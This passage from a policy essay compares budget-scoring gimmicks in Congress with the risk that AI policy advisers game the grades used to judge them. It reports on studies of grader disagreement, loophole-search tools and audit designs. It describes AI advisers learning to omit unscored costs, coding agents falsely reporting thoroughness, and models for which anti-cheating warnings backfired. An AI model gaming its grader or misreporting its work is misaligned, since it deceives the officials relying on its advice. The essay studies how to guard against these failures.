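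Budget scores are therefore harder to check than they seem, but people who disagree about one at least disagree about a number of dollars. Advice on contested values has no such shared unit. In the earlier example of disability claims, an agency could count the days saved and the errors added, but it couldn't determine from those counts how many errors a faster decision is worth. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that tests of AI systems in law, finance and medicine can mostly rely on established rules, data or scientific consensus, while policy analysis also requires weighing competing values.

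This difference strengthens the warning, because a system can keep gaming a grade indefinitely if no later event can prove the grade wrong.

### How well do graders of policy work agree?

*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of grading AI-written recommendations. The researchers gave three language models findings from 110 official reports on care homes, foster care and child protection, and asked them to recommend improvements. Three formulas scored each recommendation by its similarity to a human-written one, and the three models also acted as judges. Five experts with experience of government policymaking rated 240 recommendations, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

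None of the formulas or model judges correlated above 0.5 with the experts. Two of the three models scored their own recommendations higher. The experts also agreed little with one another.

The correlations may be low partly because the experts marked generously. In the better of two set-ups, their average ratings for fluency, coherence and relevance to the evidence were all between 2.75 and 2.97 out of 3, which left little variation for any other grader to match. The models are also old, and current ones may judge better. But the experts disagreed among themselves, so no judge could agree closely with all of them.

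The experts considered only about 60 percent of the recommendations practical enough to implement. A department that graded only on fluency, coherence and relevance would still have given the batch nearly full marks.

The second study graded laws instead of recommendations. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how strongly a law emphasises each of five goals, such as antitrust or national security. They wrote a rubric of 31 weighted lines. Their "rubric-calibrated" method converts the rubric and the law into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then measures how close the two are. They also gave the rubric to six commercial models, with a request like one a policy analyst might write.

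The table shows some results for two laws. The European Union's Digital Markets Act restrains the largest online platforms, and Colorado's AI Act is mainly about consumer protection and bias.

| Score out of 100 | Digital Markets Act, antitrust | Digital Markets Act, civil and human rights | Colorado AI Act, antitrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-calibrated method | **50** | 46 | **54** |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 79 | 29 | 0 |
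| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 | 33 | 0 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | **100** | 54 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | **100** | 60 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 78 | 55 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 45 | 0 |

The gap between 50 and 100 exaggerates the disagreement, because the calibrated method puts most of its scores between 40 and 65. It gives the Sherman Act, the founding statute of American antitrust law, only 41. All seven graders agreed on the main goal of each of the five laws they all scored. But they differed widely on secondary goals, and the commercial models' scores for civil and human rights ranged from 29 to 60 even though they had the same rubric and request. The calibrated method even scored Colorado's law higher on antitrust than the Digital Markets Act, so it is a poor guide for comparing laws.

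Carvão and colleagues say their tool measures emphasis, not whether a law is good or would work. It would be easy to game if someone used it as a grade. For each line of the rubric, the method keeps only the best-matching passage of about 200 words, so one paragraph can raise a law's score. The method also doesn't distinguish between promoting something and granting an exemption from it, so a drafter could probably raise a bill's score for protecting whistleblowers by adding a paragraph explaining that the protections don't apply. One expert they interviewed worried that a rubric with many lines might reward laws for intervening too much.

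Another weakness of the safety score is that someone has to choose its weights, which adding up dollars doesn't require. Testing requirements count for 25 percent of the score and whistleblower protections for 10 percent. The researchers based such weights on existing policies and expert opinion, but the experts found them too abstract to criticise as numbers.

### A gimmick that nobody intended

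When Congress moves a due date by a month to improve a score, somebody knows why. House Speaker Dennis Hastert said openly in 2003 that the tax cuts' expiry dates were not meant to last. Reporters can ask the people who wrote a provision what it is for, and colleagues who dislike the answer can object.

An AI adviser that learned in training to recommend patching roads may have no aim like a drafter's. The official who forwards the plan may believe in it, and the developer may never have thought about roads. In that case, nobody could answer the reporter's question. The gaming would be harder to find, and a rule against *deliberate* manipulation would miss it.

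Gaming by an AI adviser may be easier to stop than gaming of budget scores. The House passed the 2015 budget deal even though its own Budget Committee had called pension smoothing a gimmick, because the deal needed smoothing as an offset. If an adviser's bad habit serves nobody, a city that discovers the habit has no reason to defend it, but this doesn't hold when an official wanted the result.

### Who can see the flaw?

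Budget gimmicks appear in public documents, which experts read soon after they are released. Negotiators filed the 2015 budget deal on the night of October 26. The next day, in *The Budget Deal* (2015), the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget criticised the deal's pension smoothing and pointed out that the deal counted savings in Social Security's disability program twice, once to pay for new spending and once to strengthen the program's trust fund. After CBO published its score, the Committee listed $20 billion of phony or double-counted savings, including $3 billion from crop insurance that lawmakers had already promised to give back.

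President Obama signed the deal on November 2, according to the House Budget Committee Democrats. The gimmicks were still in it after six days of accurate public criticism. The criticism did leave a record that later critics could use, and it let anyone interested discount the official total.

Advice inside a government may get none of the scrutiny that budget scores get. Outsiders may never see it, and the reviewers who do may not know enough to find its flaws. Budget watchdogs needed only a table of yearly figures and some experience to spot the gaming. But a plan that depends on a flawed model of how landlords or patients will behave could get past a competent official who checks every sum. Such cases should become more common as AI systems take on analysis that few people can follow.

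None of the studies above tested this directly by planting flaws that reviewers lacked the competence to find. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that readers of AI agents' reports could not tell which agents had skipped files. The warning is stronger for advice that is secret or hard to follow. Scoring published advice on a familiar subject differs little from budget scoring.

### How many drafts can someone test?

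Congress can test only as many drafts as the scorekeepers have time for. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Overview of Revenue Estimating Responsibilities* reports that the committee's staff received 474 requests in 1986 and 3,580 in 2004. More recently the committee has averaged about 4,000 a year, or seven or eight for each member of Congress. CBO gives individual members informal feedback when time permits, usually by phone or email.

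Software can grade thousands of drafts in a day. If one draft in a thousand exploits a loophole, as in the earlier example, a random sample of eight drafts has less than a 1 percent chance of including such a draft, while a sample of a thousand has a 63 percent chance. Human drafters do better than chance because they know where to look, as the repeated use of pension smoothing shows. But large-scale search can find loopholes that nobody knew about, so this difference in scale strengthens the warning for any grader that has loopholes.

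The limit in Congress is also starting to loosen. In April 2026 CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told senators he hoped AI tools would help his agency "get deeper into the backlog" (Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026)). The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, has begun giving offices unofficial estimates early in drafting, according to its report *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026). CRS uses two computer models that simulate a sample of taxpayers and that anyone can run.

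These models are not yet a reliable way to find gimmicks. They nearly agree on simple changes. Their estimates of the ten-year revenue from raising the top income tax rate to 39.6 percent are $459 billion and $465 billion. But their estimates for enlarging a deduction for owners of partnerships and similar businesses are $199 billion and $67 billion. A drafter who used one of them to search for a low-cost version of an obscure provision might find an error in the model that JCT's official estimate would not repeat.

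### An adviser with nothing to gain

A senator who sponsors a bill wants it to pass, and an honest account of its later costs may hurt its chances. An AI adviser doesn't need votes or donors, and it need not care whether the city adopts its plan. In this respect it could be more like CBO's estimators than like the drafters who write bills with CBO's scores in mind.

A city can also tell the adviser to report what the grade leaves out. For the road, the city might ask it to list every expected cost after year five and everyone the plan would leave worse off, whether or not those effects count toward the grade. An adviser that followed this instruction would mention the rebuild. Congress has no comparable way to make a bill's sponsors disclose its weaknesses.

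The instruction works only for effects the adviser can foresee, and training on grades may have taught the adviser to leave them out. Instructions can also backfire, as warnings against cheating did with a few models in Kouremetis's tests. Officials still have their own interests and can delete the list of unscored effects before anyone else reads it. Even so, the instruction is the best reason to think scored AI advice could turn out better than scored legislation. An extra paragraph on unscored effects takes almost no effort to produce, and a department can compare the answers with and without the instruction.

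### Is gaming a tolerable price for a common yardstick?

Someone could accept all of this and still conclude from Congress's experience that scoring is worthwhile. The Joint Committee on Taxation aims for estimates that are "accurate, consistent, fair, and impartial". Without such estimates, each sponsor would bring a favourable figure from a friendly economist, and Congress would have no agreed number to base its rules on. Even the Mercatus Center's critic accepted that imprecise estimates have value for this reason. Scores have sometimes restrained Congress, and gimmicks account for only part of the savings in a typical deal. By the watchdog's count, about four-fifths of the savings in the 2015 deal were genuine.

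On this view, a department would be worse off if it refused to grade AI advice because grades can be gamed. Even a crude grade applies the same test to every plan. Without one, the director would still have to choose a plan, and might choose the most persuasively written one or the one a favourite colleague supports.

This is a good argument for having a score, but its strength depends on how much of a plan's value the score covers. Suppose, using invented figures, that grading makes the scored aspects of a plan 20 percent better and the unscored aspects 10 percent worse. If the scored aspects make up three-quarters of the plan's value, the plan improves by 12.5 percent overall, but if they make up only a quarter, it gets 2.5 percent worse. With these figures, grading improves the plan as long as the scored share is above one-third.

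Omissions can matter more than gimmicks. In the 2015 deal, the unscored interest was almost twice as large as all the gimmicks together. But people can roughly agree on what a budget score leaves out. When advice involves contested values, they may not agree on how much the score covers. Someone who thinks homelessness policy is mainly about getting people indoors this winter will find the city's housing grade fairly complete, while someone who cares most about stable homes and nearby schools will think it misses most of what matters. They could agree that the grade was calculated correctly and still disagree about whether to use it.

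A budget score is also meant to measure only a bill's effect on the budget. Members of Congress can vote for a larger child tax credit because it reduces poverty, whatever JCT says it costs, and they can make that case in public. But the housing director who reads only the plans with the best grades does not get to consider the other plans.

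## Which repairs have worked on budget scores, and would they work on AI advice?

Congress has changed its rules several times to stop particular gimmicks. Changes to how scorekeepers add up a bill have mostly worked, though only against the gimmicks they specifically cover, while rules that depend on Congress punishing itself have failed.

### A ban on some timing shifts

In 2010 Congress told CBO to ignore certain timing shifts when it estimates a bill's effect for the PAYGO rules. Congress's *Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010* defines only two moves as timing shifts, and other moves with the same effect still count as savings:

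| Way to improve a ten-year score | Does the 2010 law stop it? |
|---|---|
| Delay mandatory spending from year 10 to year 11 | **yes** |
| Bring revenue forward from year 11 to year 10 | **yes** |
| Bring a spending cut forward from year 11 to year 10 | no |
| Bring insurance premiums forward from year 11 to year 10 | apparently not |
| Gain revenue early and lose it gradually over later years | no |

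The 2015 budget deal used all three of the moves that the law leaves open. It squeezed a year of Medicare cuts into the window, collected pension insurance premiums a month early and extended pension smoothing. (The law doesn't mention premiums, but scorekeepers record them as negative spending, so they seem to fall outside its definition.)

Congress had used the gap before. In *Budget Gimmicks Increase Federal Spending and Mask True Costs of Legislation*, Bogie (2017), then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes an earlier bill on doctors' pay that brought forward about $2.1 billion of Medicare cuts. In 2015 the Senate Budget Committee proposed a broader ban on counting timing shifts, but negotiators dropped it from the final budget resolution, and the deal that exploited the gap followed later that year.

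The narrow ban still seems to have done some good. The best-known shifts since 2010 are all of kinds it doesn't cover, as one would expect if the banned kinds no longer improved budget scores.

The 2010 PAYGO law also named one gimmick, the long-term care insurance program, and kept its savings off the PAYGO scorecards. The program, which would collect premiums years before paying most benefits, was part of the Affordable Care Act, which passed a month later. CRS puts the excluded savings at $78.6 billion over ten years. Sponsors could still cite those savings in the health law's official score, because the exclusion applied only to PAYGO.

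### The Senate's objection to later deficits

A Senate rule, whose current version dates from 2015, lets a senator object to any bill that would add more than $5 billion to deficits in any of the four decades after the budget window, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points of Order*. Overriding the objection takes 60 votes.

The limit still allows small shifts. The early pension premiums moved only $2.6 billion, and the 2015 extension of pension smoothing was likely to lose about $5 billion in its second decade. Because the rule applies to the whole bill, later savings elsewhere in it can also hide a larger shift.

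The 60-vote requirement adds little for an ordinary bill, which usually needs 60 votes to end debate anyway. It could matter more for a reconciliation bill, but whether the bill breaks the limit depends on the Budget Committee's figures. In 2025 senators voted 53 to 47 to let the committee's chairman choose the baseline behind those figures, The Hill reported. The requirement is also easy to remove because it comes from a budget resolution, and a simple majority could repeal it in the next one, as the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget points out.

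### Caps on phony cuts

An appropriations bill can make room for other spending by cutting a mandatory program. Budget staff call such provisions CHIMPs, short for "changes in mandatory programs". Some save money, but many only delay a payment by a year or cancel money that nobody was going to spend.

Congress can count the same delayed spending as a saving year after year, as it does with the Crime Victims Fund, which collects criminal fines. By law the fund should pay out its whole balance each year, according to *Changes in Mandatory Programs* (2018), a bulletin by the Senate Budget Committee's Republican staff. An appropriations bill limits the payout, and the money held back counts as a saving. The limit expires the next year, so Congress can hold the same money back again. In 2018 this produced a saving of $10.2 billion on paper.

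When the money returns the next year, it doesn't count against that year's limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Rules Pertaining to Changes in Mandatory Program Spending in Appropriations Bills* (2026) explains that only the first year's effect counts against appropriations, and later effects go into the baseline for mandatory spending.

Senate Republicans wanted to phase out CHIMPs of this kind by 2021. The compromise that passed in 2015 capped them at $19.1 billion for 2016 and lowered the cap to $15 billion by 2019 (Roll Call's *Discretionary Spending Offsets Weakened* (2015)). The table compares the Senate's cap with what Congress did:

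| Fiscal year | Cap, $ billion | CHIMPs that saved nothing, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 19.1 | about 18.5 |
| 2017 | 19.1 | about 19 |
| 2018 | 17.0 | **17.0** |
| 2024 | none | about 18 |

The 2016 figure is from The Daily Signal's *A $19-Billion Congressional Accounting Gimmick*, which reported that $18.6 billion of CHIMPs would save only $65 million over ten years. The 2017 figure is from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Gimmicks in the FY 17 Omnibus Bill*. For 2018, the Senate bulletin lists four provisions that total exactly $17 billion.

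Congress therefore obeyed the caps but treated them as amounts it was free to use. The caps may have prevented something worse, and lowering the cap did lower the total. But the total for 2018 was no smaller than before the caps existed. In 2011, CHIMPs of all kinds had produced net savings of $17.5 billion, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Restricting Use of CHIMP Savings Would Backtrack on Bipartisan Budget Deal*.

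The Center, which is liberal, used the 2011 figure to argue against tighter caps. It said negotiators had set the spending limits knowing that CHIMPs would let Congress exceed them, so banning CHIMPs would have cut funding below what both parties had agreed. That account of the bargain is fair, but in giving it the Center conceded that the published limits were not the real ones.

The caps ended after fiscal 2021. The Congressional Budget Office's *Status of Discretionary Appropriations Report* (2024) shows CHIMPs reducing spending authority for 2024 by $44.1 billion, but actual spending over ten years by only $26.0 billion. The difference is the figure of about $18 billion in the table. Phony savings had not grown sharply without the caps, perhaps partly because the Crime Victims Fund had less money to hold back. Its balance fell from $12.1 billion in 2015 to $1.29 billion in February 2024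 (both figures from the Congressional Research Service).

One of the 2024 provisions was scored as a saving even though it was expected to increase deficits. Congress cancelled $20.2 billion of the money it had given the IRS. CBO expected the weaker enforcement to lose $38.0 billion in revenue by 2033, but the scoring guideline counts only a CHIMP's effect on spending, not revenue. The cancellation therefore made room for other spending while adding at least $17.8 billion to deficits. The old caps would not have stopped it, because they applied only to CHIMPs that failed to reduce spending.

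### A penalty that Congress cancels

PAYGO's penalty has the worst record, because Congress has never let the automatic cuts take effect. CRS found that between 2010 and 2025 Congress passed 82 measures that kept some or all of their costs off the scorecards, and five laws that erased the balances. Together they removed $17.1 trillion from the ten-year scorecard.

The resets have grown. The first, in 2018, erased a credit of $55 billion, but the next two erased debits of $8 billion and $40 billion. The reset of December 2024 erased $2.4 trillion, and the one that followed the 2025 tax law erased $4.4 trillion. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) reported that neither scorecard showed a debit.

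Before the 2024 reset, Congress had used timing shifts to postpone the penalty. The 2021 pandemic relief law put about $2 trillion on the scorecards, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard*. Congress then moved the 2022 debits to 2023, and a year later it moved the 2023 and 2024 debits to 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It set the debits to zero just before they came due.

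Cancelling the penalty usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, which should give the minority some power over an expensive law. But the automatic cuts would hit Medicare and other programs that both parties want to protect, so the minority has little reason to insist on the cuts. A smaller penalty aimed at the law that triggered it might have been easier to enforce.

### Would better arithmetic help?

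The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget proposed a repair for each gimmick in 2018. Several would change how scorekeepers add up the years, and the earlier pension example shows what each would catch. A company skips a $100 contribution in year 1 and makes it up later, and the government's true gain is zero:

| Scoring method | Contribution made up in year 10 | Contribution made up in year 12 |
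|---|---|---|
| Ten-year sum, as now | −15 | **+35** |
| Effect in year 10 only | −50 | 0 |
| Ten-year sum with interest | 0 | **+50** |
| Present value over ten years | 0 | **+35** |
| Present value over twenty years | 0 | 0 |

A *final-year test* would bar a bill from raising the deficit in year ten. It would catch slow phase-ins, such as the 2001 estate tax cuts, which cost most in the last year. It would also catch temporary savings that pay for permanent costs. For example, a 2014 House bill would have made a permanent change in doctors' pay that cost $138 billion, and covered it with a five-year delay of the health insurance mandate that saved $159 billion. But the test would reward sponsors for moving savings into year ten, as the 2015 deal did, or for ending a tax cut in year nine.

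Counting interest would discourage bills that spend early and save late. In the committee's example, borrowing $100 billion in 2018 and repaying it in 2027 adds $28 billion of interest that the usual score leaves out. Counting interest under PAYGO would require changing the law, which expressly excludes it. But as the table shows, counting interest also makes pension smoothing look better when the repayment falls outside the window, because the early revenue appears to save ten years of interest.

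Present value handles interest correctly, but it needs a horizon long enough to include the repayment. People would also argue over the discount rate. A sponsor whose costs come late would ask for a high rate, much as Congress gave companies a higher one when it created the pension corridor.

For pension smoothing, the committee proposed a more direct rule that would not count savings from any provision that significantly raises deficits after the budget window. The rule would stop smoothing without changing how anyone scores other bills, but sponsors would argue about what "significantly" means.

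Scoring temporary policies as permanent would remove the advantage of a fake expiry date. The committee would apply the rule only to new laws and exempt policies that Congress declares truly temporary, such as disaster relief. Sponsors would have a reason to misuse that exemption. PAYGO's existing exemption for emergencies kept $2.0 trillion off the ten-year scorecard between 2010 and 2025, although most of that was pandemic spending in 2020.

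The rule would also let Congress claim savings from ending spending that was never going to continue. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, lawmakers approved $41 billion of disaster relief, and CBO's baseline included the same amount every year. Cutting that projected spending would have scored as saving $302 billion over ten years. Congress didn't do this, but some senators tried to pay for veterans' benefits with "cuts" to war spending that was already ending.

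Longer estimates would help with preventive health care, where a program may cost money now and prevent illness fifteen years later. The Preventive Health Savings Act, which the House passed in 2024 but the Senate did not, would have had CBO, at committee leaders' request, look for such savings in the two decades after the budget window. The results would have informed members without counting under the budget rules. That would have limited the damage from a bad forecast, but it would also have kept accurately forecast savings from offsetting a bill's cost. Sponsors would have asked for long estimates only when they expected savings.

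The committee would instead require second-decade estimates for bills in general, where possible. Such estimates would have been useful in 2015, when Congress passed a law on doctors' pay that added $140 billion to debt in its first decade and, by the committee's estimate, more than $500 billion over two decades.

### Hiding the horizon from the adviser

A city that grades AI advice could borrow from this record, and it can rewrite its grading program far more easily than Congress can amend a budget law. It could also keep the scoring horizon secret, which Congress could hardly do. If the score stops after year five, an adviser without that information can't deliberately delay a cost until year six to avoid having it counted.

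In the road example, repairing costs 100 now, while patching costs 20 now and 150 in year six. Suppose the city picks a horizon between five and fourteen years at random, after the adviser has submitted its plans, and uses the same horizon for all of them. The rebuild escapes only if the city draws five, which happens one time in ten. On average patching scores

$$20 + 0.9 \times 150 = 155$$

so an adviser that wants a low score will recommend the repair.

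Varying the horizon fails if the rebuild comes later. A rebuild in year twelve would count only three times in ten, so patching would score 65 on average, even though its present value at 3 percent would still be about 128. The city would again prefer the wrong plan. The range of horizons has to extend as far as the costs do.

The city doesn't need secrecy for this purpose. It could publish a rule that counts 90 percent of a cost in year six, 80 percent in year seven and so on, and get the same average scores. Secrecy is more useful for criteria whose weight doesn't decline over time, such as a check on whether displaced families can reach their old schools.

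When criteria are hidden, an honest official with a real deadline can't ask for a plan that fits it. Users who see their scores can also easily work out a hidden time horizon by submitting a single plan with a known cost in every year, because the total shows the last year counted. There is little evidence that hiding criteria prevents gaming. The SocioHack models had no access to how the simulator calculated the consequences of their plans, but they still found most of the historical loopholes.

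### A log of every draft and a scorer nobody can pick

Congress has no public log of the versions of a bill that sponsors tried, because CBO's preliminary estimates are confidential. An AI system could keep a log of drafts automatically. An auditor could use it to find out who removed a warning. A department could also use it to see how many drafts were scored, and correct the highest score for the luck involved in picking the best of that many.

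Logs of what officials ask an AI are cheap to store, but officials may stop asking candid questions if they expect others to read them. They can also try out drafts on a private chatbot and enter only the last one in the logged system. Smyth and colleagues' study of coding agents supports keeping logs, since the researchers could catch false claims of thoroughness only by comparing the reports with a record of what the agents had opened. The study doesn't show that a log would change how officials behave.

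In the road case, a log would record that an official first asked for a ten-year comparison, saw 170 against 100, and then asked for five years. A fixed scorer would prevent the second request, because someone other than the user, such as the city's auditor, would set the horizon and weights before anyone saw a plan.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has been a fifty-year test of this idea, and its estimators have stayed independent. But lawmakers choose some inputs to its estimates. In 2024 the Budget Committees told CBO to use the administration's $3.5 billion forecast of receipts from a federal mortgage insurance fund instead of its own forecast of $0.7 billion. That made room for $2.8 billion of other spending without any change in policy.

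A fixed scorer therefore needs fixed inputs too, or at least a published reason for each change. The main drawback is rigidity, because a time horizon that suits roads may be wrong for schools. An official can also get around fixed inputs by changing the question, for instance by asking only how to reopen the road by spring.

### Statements of unscored effects and later audits

A required statement of unscored effects takes little work to write but is easy to game with vague language. For example, "maintenance costs may arise later" would technically cover the rebuild. The rule should require amounts and dates, so that the plan has to mention "about 150 in year six". The statement should also stay attached to the score, or officials will delete it.

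Congress's experience suggests that disclosing a plan's flaws does little by itself, since official documents had described the flaws in both the 2015 budget deal and the 2025 tax law before Congress passed them. Disclosure may have more effect in a department where nobody needs the bad plan to be approved. The department could test this by giving some reviewers the disclosure statement with the score and others only the score.

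Audits compare a plan with what happened. They are slow, and for many policies nobody knows what would have happened without the policy, but an auditor can check a road's cost estimate once the final bill arrives.

The effect of audits on the adviser depends on how often they happen. Suppose the developer trains the adviser on its scores and on the audit results. Patching improves the five-year score by 80. If the city audits one road in five and adds the missing 150 to the grade when it finds a rebuild, patching loses 30 on average, which leaves a net gain of 50. To remove that gain, the city would have to audit more than 53 percent of roads or add more than 400 for each rebuild it finds.

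PAYGO is a reason not to rely on the larger charge, because people cancel penalties that hurt too much. Frequent audits with modest, automatic corrections are more likely to last. An official or supplier could still game them by choosing options whose costs arrive after the last audit, or by arguing for a flattering measure, such as the one that would have made Britain's probation reform look successful.

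A city that can't wait six years could test the adviser on old roads whose later costs are on record. This is quick and cheap, but a model trained on text about those roads may reproduce the recorded costs instead of predicting them.

### Searching for loopholes before adopting the rule

The last safeguard uses AI to test the rule itself. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have worked on a program called Shelter Check, which Congress, the IRS and the courts could use to find tax loopholes in a draft law or ruling before it takes effect. According to Fox Business's *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on*, the National Science Foundation paid for the work. In early experiments, GPT-3 could not handle US tax law, while GPT-4 showed promise but could not easily match a tax professional's judgement. Those models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what such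 a program could do today.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) ran a more detailed test in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* They wrote some corporate and tax rules from several countries as computer code. A language model translated a user's plain-English descriptions into the same code. A search program then tried ways for an American company with one patent to set up foreign subsidiaries and license the patent to them.

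The researchers kept only the structures that earned revenue in all four main countries and ranked them by profit after tax. These structures did the same business, so under a law without loopholes they should have kept roughly the same profit. Instead, profits fell in sharp steps down the ranking. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch tax provisions that are part of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

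Fratrič and colleagues knew about the scheme when they chose which laws to include, so they tested whether the method can recover a known loophole, not whether it can find new ones. Their principle that two plans with nearly the same real effect should get nearly the same score is still useful for any scoring rule.

A city could apply this to its five-year road score before adopting it:

| Plan | Five-year score | Present value at 3% |
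|---|---|---|
| Patch, then rebuild in year 5 | **170** | 153 |
| Patch, then rebuild in year 6 | **20** | 149 |

Delaying the rebuild by a year changes the real cost by 4 and the score by 150. A program that generated pairs of similar plans would find this gap at once, even if nobody had recognized it as a loophole.

The same tools help people who want to exploit the rules. Andrew Blair-Stanek, a law professor on the Shelter Check team, worried that large accounting firms might already be building their own. Searching once is also not enough. In SocioHack, new loopholes kept appearing after each round of patches, although they mostly earned less. The search can compare plans only on effects someone has put into the model. If nobody has recorded where the displaced families' schools are, two housing plans will look equivalent even if one sends the children across the city.
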